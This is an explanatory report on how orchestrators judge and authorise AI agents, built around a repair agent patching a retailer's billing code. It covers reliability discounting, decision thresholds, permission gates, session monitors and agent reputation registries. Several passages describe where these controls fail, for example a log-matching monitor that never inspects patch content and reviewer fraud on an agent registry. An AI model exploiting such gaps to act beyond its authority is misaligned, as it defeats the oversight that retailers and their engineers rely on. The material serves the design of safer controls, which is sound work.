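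### Discounting a source by its reliability

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with evidence from sources that may be unreliable. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, represents an opinion about a statement with three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). With r observations in favour and s against,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

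With no observations, the opinion is entirely uncertain. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability someone would assign before seeing any evidence. The expected probability is b + a × u.

When an orchestrator hears an opinion from someone else, it multiplies the belief and disbelief by its own belief, t, that the source is knowledgeable and truthful:

new b = t × b, new d = t × d, new u = 1 − t × (b + d)

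The orchestrator has two reports about the repair agent, one from the evaluator and one from the provider. Its belief in the evaluator is 0.8 and its belief in the provider is 0.1. The base rate is 0.7 because unknown agents succeed about 70% of the time.

| Report | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's 19 of 20, at face value | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 93% |
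| Evaluator's 19 of 20, discounted | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 88% |
| Provider's 97 of 100, at face value | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Provider's 97 of 100, discounted | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 73% |

After discounting, the provider's result barely moves the orchestrator from 70%, even though it looks better than the evaluator's at face value. Distrust makes the provider's statement count as uncertainty instead of evidence that the agent is bad. Jøsang chose this interpretation deliberately, because someone who doubts an adviser may have no reason to believe the opposite of the advice.

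The rule is still in use. *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to neural networks, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the same formula for trust between people online. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) has a simpler method for groups of language-model agents. Each agent combines its own experience of a peer with others' reports, but gives the reports less weight so that they can't overwhelm its own observations.

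A provider's admissions deserve more belief than its boasts. The orchestrator can account for this difference by working out a separate likelihood ratio for each statement, but not by using a single trust number for the provider.

Subjective logic combines sources differently depending on whether they overlap. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use cumulative fusion for independent evidence, which adds up the observations. Two separate tests with 19 successes out of 20 each would count as 38 out of 40. For dependent evidence they use averaging fusion, so two reports of the same 20 runs would count as one. They treat opinions as independent only if their sources of evidence do not overlap.

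The order in which reports are combined and discounted can also matter. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) describe a case in which Alice partly trusts Bob's advice and Bob runs experiments on the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday. If Alice combines Bob's two reports and then discounts the result to reflect her partial trust in him, her belief is 0.227. If she discounts each report first and then combines them, it is 0.314. The evidence is the same, but the second method counts her trust in Bob twice.

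Škorić and colleagues fix this by reducing the amount of evidence instead of multiplying the opinion. With a factor of 0.8, 20 bugs would count as 16, and both orders would give the same answer. But a million bugs would count as 800,000, so a long enough test could overcome almost any doubt about the evaluator. Under Jøsang's rule, a million bugs with a 95% pass rate would still leave an uncertainty of 0.2 and an expected success rate of 90%. Jøsang's rule is closer to the truth when the whole test may be broken, because adding more bugs wouldn't make the test any more reliable.

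Herd and colleagues also require a separate judgement about each step from evidence to conclusion. The repair agent's test covered single-function bugs, and tonight's bug may not be one. If there is an 80% chance that it is, and the agent fixes only half of other bugs, its chance of success after a perfect test is

0.8 × 94.9% + 0.2 × 50% = 85.9%

This is below the 90% bar, although nothing is wrong with the test or the evaluator. The retailer would have to be about 89% sure that the bug is the kind tested before using the agent.

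### When nobody knows the numbers

The orchestrator doesn't know what share of agents are competent, how often weak ones make false claims, or how likely a test is to be broken. Precise-looking results from guessed inputs could be worse than admitting that it doesn't know. But the retailer has to decide tonight, and it can try a range of guesses to see whether the decision changes.

| Share of agents that are competent | After the claim | After a pass, e = 0 | After a pass, e = 1% | After a pass, e = 5% | After a pass, e = 10% |
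|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.8% | 94.8% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% |
| 30% | 71.2% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 78.3% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 92.8% | 90.9% |

Each figure is the chance that the patch will work. If a decision requires a 90% chance, the agent's claim is never enough. Passing a test is always enough when e is 1% or less, but when e is 5% or 10%, it depends on how common competent agents are.

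Other guesses give much the same result for the claim. With a ratio of 1.1, the claim changes the decision only if the share of competent agents is between about 84.5% and 85.7%. At a 30% share, a claim would raise the chance of success to 76% if only half of the weak agents' providers made it, and to 90% only if fewer than about 7% did. The result for the test is also fairly stable. If weak agents fixed 80% of bugs instead of 60%, a pass would be much less informative, with a ratio of about 11, but the chance of success would still be 92.3% because weak agents would fail less often.

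The evaluator can measure part of e by running the whole test on agents she knows are weak and counting how many pass. If none pass in about 60 such tests, she can be fairly confident that lenient scoring and similar faults let weak agents pass less than 5% of the time. She would still have to judge the chance of a swapped model separately.

The retailer may also have trouble putting a price on angry customers. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) say in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* that the same problem hindered Pauker and Kassirer's model in medicine, because a doctor had to quantify every harm in advance. They start from the probability instead. If a patient has a 20% chance of needing treatment, treating is worthwhile only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. A doctor can often judge whether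 it is without quantifying the harm of either mistake.

For the repair agent, the break-even point is p / (1 − p), the largest loss the retailer should risk as a multiple of the gain:

| Evidence | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 times the gain |
| The provider's claim | 2.5 times |
| A pass, with an e of 10% | 6.6 times |
| A pass, with an e of 5% | 9.2 times |
| A pass in a perfect test | 18.8 times |

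The retailer now only has to decide whether charging customers twice would be more than about nine times as bad as a successful repair would be good. That may be easy to judge even if the retailer can't put a dollar figure on either outcome.

People may still not act on the calculations. *The threshold model revisited* reports that clinicians don't widely use threshold models at the bedside, and that they often act above or below the threshold that expected gains and losses imply. Nixon and colleagues also discuss a study by Morgan and colleagues in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test. A retailer's staff could make the same mistake with an agent that has just passed a test, so it would help if they wrote down their estimates before the result arrives.

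A competent agent still fails on 5% of bugs. Even if the retailer is certain the agent is competent, it shouldn't rely on that alone when the loss from a failure would be more than 19 times the gain from a success. For a payment system, where the loss might be 99 times the gain, the agent would need a 99% success rate, so the retailer would have to check the patch itself or give the job to its engineer.

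## How protocols turn evidence into permission to act

The retailer can work out these probabilities for one billing bug, but its orchestrator needs a rule it can apply to every patch. A gate is the point where software allows an action, holds it for review or refuses it. Most published designs sort the evidence into a few levels and attach a fixed rule to each, rather than calculating probabilities at the gate. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a continuous trust score would let an agent gain permission little by little through persuasion, whereas people can audit or revoke a level in one step.

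### Ability and permission

Even if the repair agent can fix the billing code, it still needs permission to change it. Two Internet-Drafts, working documents that engineers circulate through the IETF, deal with this kind of permission. *External Verifier Contract* (2026) covers how software can check whether an agent is authorised to take an action at that moment. In *ORPRG Permit Receipts* (2026), a verifier checks a permit's scope, dates and issuer, and whether it has been revoked or already used. An agent could pass all of these checks without being competent to do the task.

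*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why even a valid purchase shouldn't give an agent new authority. In its example, an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, payment and delivery receipt are in order, but the machine comes with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks. Zhu and Wang's system quarantines whatever an agent acquires until it has checked the provider's records to establish what the resource can do. If that evidence is missing or ambiguous, the system grants nothing. In a trial with 18 staged cases, the two harmless ones finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorisation. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so the trial checks their design but provides little evidence about real attackers.

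By the same reasoning, a valid agent card shouldn't give the repair agent any authority, because it shows only who wrote the description. If hiring the agent also created a login for the customer database, the retailer would have to approve that login separately.

In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the card's list of skills with signed credentials. Before hiring an agent, the orchestrator would check who issued each credential, whether it belongs to that agent, whether it is current and whether its permissions fit. Later stages could narrow those permissions but never widen them. Zou and colleagues claim this would stop agents from advertising skills they don't have. But a skill's distributor issues its credential, and none of the checks covers how often the skill works.

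### Four levels for a skill

Metere uses "skill" for a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. Suppose the provider sells its repair method in this form and the retailer loads it into an agent on its own machines. The package includes a signed manifest, a file that lists the kinds of action the skill may take, such as reading some files, overwriting others or making payments. The manifest also states one of four verification levels:

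| Level | What someone has done | Irreversible actions on the manifest's list | Other irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing beyond checking the signature and security clearance | Need approval | Need approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read the skill and attests that it stays within the list | Automatic, with a log entry | Need approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a trial with agents that tried to do damage: in every round, the log of approved actions matched the changes that took place | Automatic, with a running check of the log | Need approval |
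| Formal | Software has also checked a proof that the skill stays within the list | As for "tested" | Need approval |

In one passage, Metere has the gate refuse unlisted actions outright instead of asking for approval. The "formal" level is an aspiration for now.

Every skill starts as unverified, and a signature alone can't raise its level. Whoever runs the system sets the level before work starts, and the agent can't change it during the session. If the agent edits the skill with permission, someone has to verify the new version before the next session.

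An action is irreversible if the retailer's system can't restore the earlier state by itself. Changing a file is reversible because the system can hold the changed version in memory and discard it later. Charging a customer's card is irreversible because a refund depends on the bank and can't undo an overdraft the charge has already caused.

Metere expects people who must approve every irreversible action to start approving everything by habit. Verification is meant to reserve their attention for actions that nobody has vouched for. A broker decides each request, and the retailer can set it up to ask an engineer, follow a written policy or consult a remote service.

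Requests for approval already stop at the declared level, when a trusted signer has read the skill but nobody has run it. This is outside endorsement without a test, the same kind of evidence as TRUSTe's privacy seals. Passing a test doesn't further reduce the approvals a skill needs, but it adds a check during the session that compares the changes that took place with those the log records as approved and completed. If they don't match, the system ends the session. An unapproved change to a file would cause a mismatch, and so would an approved change made to the wrong file.

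Metere tested this check in 27,000 simulated runs, a fifth of them clean and the rest with one of four planted faults. It caught every fault and raised no false alarms. But these faults make the comparison fail by definition, so the result mainly shows that the program works as designed.

The comparison covers the type of action and its target but not the content. Suppose the skill's manifest allows it to overwrite the billing function, and the agent's patch charges customers twice. The agent changed a file it was allowed to change and the log records the change, so the session continues. Metere acknowledges this gap. It matters to the retailer because a skill can reach the tested level without anyone measuring how often its repairs work, and the engineer who might have noticed the double charge no longer sees the patch.

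### A gate that halts when unsure

*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a stricter check on any factual claim before an agent acts on it. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed. In the version of 1 October 2026, a verifier reports one of four results for a claim: verified, contradicted, indeterminate or not evaluated. It also reports its confidence and whether the claim survived attempts to undermine it with hostile input (adversarial probing).

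The gate returns "act" only if the claim is verified, the confidence reaches a set threshold and the claim has survived probing. In every other case it returns "halt", even for a well-supported claim that nobody has probed. It also halts if the receipt (the signed record of the result) is missing, damaged or expired. If a verifier's software crashes, the verifier must report the crash and may not present it as a finding about the claim.

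The receipt names the published rules that turned the result into "act" or "halt" and contains a hash of them. In Krausz's June version, the orchestrator can repeat this decision itself. It checks the signature, fetches the rules, compares their hash with the one in the receipt, and applies the rules again to confirm that it gets the same answer. Nobody may change a set of rules after publication, so an auditor can check an old decision against the rules used at the time.

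As with Pramāṇa's check, getting the same answer doesn't show that the verifier was right. Krausz requires verifiers to name the dataset they used to calibrate their confidence and to publish their scoring method, which helps outsiders find inflated figures. One working implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims for testing fact-checkers, so its verdicts can't be assumed correct.

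Receipts can go out of date in three ways. If the signature has expired, the gate halts. If the verifier hasn't recently checked its confidence against known answers, the relying party can choose whether to accept the receipt. If the evidence is too old, the receipt can still help someone review a past decision but can't support a new action.

The age of the evidence is measured from when the verifier retrieved it, so a test report from May counts as fresh if the verifier fetched it today. As with Pramāṇa's records, the orchestrator has to check separately that the report covers the version it is hiring.

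### The billing bug under both sets of rules

Suppose the patch would overwrite the live billing function. The retailer counts this overwrite as irreversible because the billing job runs immediately. Under Krausz's rules, the retailer requires a receipt for the claim that version 2.3 repairs at least 80% of single-function bugs.

| What the orchestrator has | Metere's levels | Krausz's gate |
|---|---|---|
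| The provider's signed description | Unverified: the patch needs approval | Halt |
| A trusted signer's word that the skill changes only the billing function | Declared: the patch goes live | Halt |
| An outside test with 95 of 100 bugs repaired | Unverified: the patch needs approval | Act, if the claim also survived adversarial probing |
| The signer's word and the outside test | Declared: the patch goes live | Act, on the same condition |

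The two sets of rules treat the provider's own word in almost the same way, but they differ on the second and third rows. Metere's rules depend on evidence that the skill stays within bounds, whereas this receipt is about whether its repairs work. The evaluator's 100 ordinary bugs might not even satisfy Krausz's gate, because she may not have tried to mislead the agent. The draft leaves the methods of adversarial probing to others, so the retailer would have to decide what counts as probing.

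The retailer could combine the two by having Metere's broker consult a service that requires Krausz's receipt. But the retailer would have to leave the skill at the unverified level, because at any higher level the system approves listed actions automatically, without requiring the receipt.

Fixed rules make both gates easy to audit. Metere points out that two operators who apply the same written policy to the same requests will reach the same decisions. An engineer who asks why the patch went live can find the rule that allowed it, and a provider can learn beforehand what evidence it needs. With a probability model, the engineer and provider would also have to agree on the share of competent agents and the chance of a broken test, two numbers nobody knows.

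The rules give up some accuracy because a confidence threshold applies to the truth of the claim, not to the chance that the patch will work. Suppose an agent fixes 95 of 100 test bugs, and every long-run success rate was equally likely beforehand. It is then almost certain that the agent repairs at least 80% of such bugs. But an agent that repairs exactly 80% would fall short of the 90% the retailer needs when a failure loses nine times what a success gains. The claim should say "at least 90%", which the same score makes about 95% probable.

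A similar problem arises when permission depends on several claims. The retailer might require one receipt for the agent's success rate, another for its version and a third for the type of bug. In Krausz's June version, all of them must return "act". If the claims are independent and each is 90% probable, every receipt meets a 90% threshold, but the chance that all three claims are true is only 73%.

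A fixed threshold also stays the same no matter how much a failure would cost. The retailer can compensate by choosing a stricter set of rules for payments than for internal reports. This gives it a few coarse thresholds instead of one for each job, which is probably good enough when it can't estimate that cost exactly.

Halting when a record is missing also lets whoever supplies the records block an action by withholding one. Chandra (2026), in *Agent Discovery Corroboration*, notes that a signature can't stop a registry from withholding an agent's record or giving different records to different customers. The draft proposes asking several registries and comparing their answers. If fewer than two answers are usable, the result is "insufficient" instead of agreement. The comparison could reveal that one registry is hiding the repair agent's test result, but extra copies of the result don't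 make it more reliable.

### Authority that grows with a track record

Tomašev and colleagues would base an agent's authority on the job and the agent's track record. Agents could get standing permission for routine jobs with reversible results. An agent with little history would work under limits, such as compulsory oversight and a cap on transaction value, and would earn more freedom by doing jobs well.

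Under these protocols, even a good fixed credential is not enough for high-stakes work. The retailer would give the repair agent access to the billing code only for the duration of the job and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. If the agent's reputation suddenly dropped or monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel its access and the access of any agents it had hired.

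An agent that hires another could pass on only the access that the smaller job needs. It would also have to check the other agent's work and be responsible to the retailer for it. If the repair agent hired a cheaper agent to write the patch, the repair agent's provider would still be responsible for a double charge caused by the patch.

After each job, the customer would sign a credential stating what the agent completed, when and to what specification. These credentials are useful evidence because a customer saw the result. But an agent could build a spotless record by accepting only easy jobs, and a customer could falsely report failures to hurt a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer credentials for specific kinds of work over a single score. Fifty successful changes to web pages should carry little weight when the next job involves a payment system.

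The paper proposes a framework but leaves much of the detail to whoever builds it. A retailer that adopted it would still have to decide how much freedom to give an agent after a certain number of successful jobs, and the answer would depend on how easily someone could fake those jobs.

### An open registry in its first months

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls), is meant to provide such a record. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and consists of three registries. One gives each agent an identity and links to its description of itself, another stores customer feedback, and the third is for independent checks of an agent's work. Feedback is intended for low-stakes jobs. For higher stakes, the standard suggests stronger evidence, such as a check by a validator that repeats the work with its own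 money at risk.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered by then, but they found no confirmed deployment on the main networks of the third registry, which is meant for outside validation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
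| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's summary calls the services in the second row "live", but the researchers counted the services that each file declares, so some may not work. Many of the other registrations are placeholders, and on Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description. A placeholder does little harm if the orchestrator ignores it, but the number of registrations is a very poor guide to how many agents are for hire.

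To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each account to the first account that had sent it money and flagged groups with a common source. This method could flag honest people who happened to get their first funds from the same place, and it could miss a careful cheat who used separate sources, so the percentages could be too high or too low. The BNB figure also comes from only 76 reviewers. But the fourth row of the table doesn't depend on this method, and it shows that almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent.

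Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The registry's built-in score is a plain average of ratings that can take practically any value. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero. Customers also used the rating field for different things, from scores out of five to revenue in dollars. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more top rating would be enough to raise the median agent's score to 90. Leaving a rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum.

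If the retailer gave more freedom to every agent with a score of 90, the repair agent's provider could buy that freedom for less than the price of a stamp. The standard's documentation warns against averaging all feedback and leaves others to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no system for judging reviewers had yet emerged.

They recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence, requiring a settled payment or confirmed task behind every review, and making influence cost more as the value at stake rises. These changes would make fake reviews more expensive, but a provider could still use other accounts to pay its own agent for real jobs. Reviews would therefore be better evidence that a transaction took place than that the work was good.

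### When nobody has tested the agent

Even without an outside test or a reliable record, the retailer can still change the job to require less trust in the agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until each piece has a result that someone can check, and delegating a piece only after settling how to check its result.

For the billing bug, the retailer's engineer could first write a test that fails if any customer pays twice. The repair agent would then change one function in a copy of the system. The retailer would run last month's invoices through the copy and compare every total with what customers paid. The engineer would then decide whether to release the patch. The agent never needs access to payments, and nobody has to estimate how good it is at repairing code in general.

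The checks can miss faults in cases they don't cover. Last month's invoices, for example, may not include a customer who changes plan halfway through a payment, and that change could trigger the fault. Small pieces that work separately can also fail when combined. A timing fault between two services may not appear in a test of either one, and a job that consists mostly of such interactions is hard to divide into pieces that can be checked separately.

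The retailer can also limit the damage by releasing the patch to a tenth of its customers first. Suppose a failed patch would normally lose nine times what a good one gains, so the retailer needs a 90% chance of success. If the smaller release cuts the loss to a tenth and leaves the gain unchanged, a chance of about 47% is enough. An untested agent with a 70% chance of success would then be worth using. This works only if someone looks for double charges before the other customers get the patch.

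The response to a failure should also depend on reversibility. If an agent fails at a reversible task, Tomašev and colleagues would let the orchestrator automatically reassign it to another agent. If the failure is serious and irreversible, the system should stop or call a person. An orchestrator that kept assigning new agents to repair a live payment system could turn one double charge into several.

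Payment can also wait for the result. The retailer would put the fee in escrow, an account that neither side controls, and the provider would add a deposit. The retailer could challenge the work within a fixed period by putting up a deposit of its own, and a panel would settle the dispute if software couldn't. Customers might not notice a double charge until they read their statements. If the challenge period had ended by then, the provider would keep the money and lose only reputation, so for billing work the period should last at least one full billing cycle.

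The simplest fallback is to have an engineer approve every patch. That is reasonable for one bug tonight, but Tomašev and colleagues, like Metere, worry that people who see too many requests stop reading them. They suggest letting safe, routine work through and asking for a written justification only when stakes or uncertainty are high. If the engineer has to approve hundreds of trivial changes, their approval of the billing patch is weak evidence that anyone examined it.

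### The cost to new agents

Mandatory testing could shut out new agents. Suppose an outside test costs $5,000. A provider with 10,000 jobs can recover that by charging 50 cents more per job, but one with ten jobs would have to charge $500 more. Each new version needs another paid test, and young products change often. Requiring a track record creates a similar problem, because a new agent can't build one without first getting work. Eventually, only a few established providers might remain, with less reason to improve.

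A new agent could start without an outside test if its authority is limited to small, reversible jobs. After 60 repairs without a failure, a customer can be fairly sure that the agent's failure rate on similar jobs is below 5%, but not that it would do as well on other kinds of jobs.

The customer can also pay for the test. In the earlier example, a sound test was worth about $5,500 to a retailer with 50 similar jobs, so the retailer might reasonably pay to test a promising newcomer. It would have less reason to do so if competitors could use the result for free, and a group of retailers would do better to share the cost.

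Without testing, a good new agent may lose more business than an established one. Customers can't tell it from a weak agent, so they will tend to choose a provider they already know. In the example from the previous section, an unknown agent had about a 70% chance of fixing the bug, and a clean pass in a sound test raised that to 95%. An established agent with years of successful repairs would gain much less from the same test. Open registration didn't solve this problem for ERC-8004, where a new agent's few honest reviews could easily be lost among thousands of fake ones. Requiring proof of payment for each review would help against fake reviews but might disadvantage agents that have no customers yet. Xiong and colleagues leave the effects on new agents to later research.

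Tomašev and colleagues worry about a related exclusion, in which customers who can't afford verified work have to accept riskier agents. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for certain classes of work, such as financial transactions and health data. They expect that without such rules, agents will skip expensive checks to compete on price.

The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that requires the same test for every job and makes the provider pay each time. It is much weaker if the requirement depends on what could go wrong. A new repair agent could then work on internal reports without a certificate, but it would need an outside test or an engineer's approval of each patch before it changed the code that charges customers.
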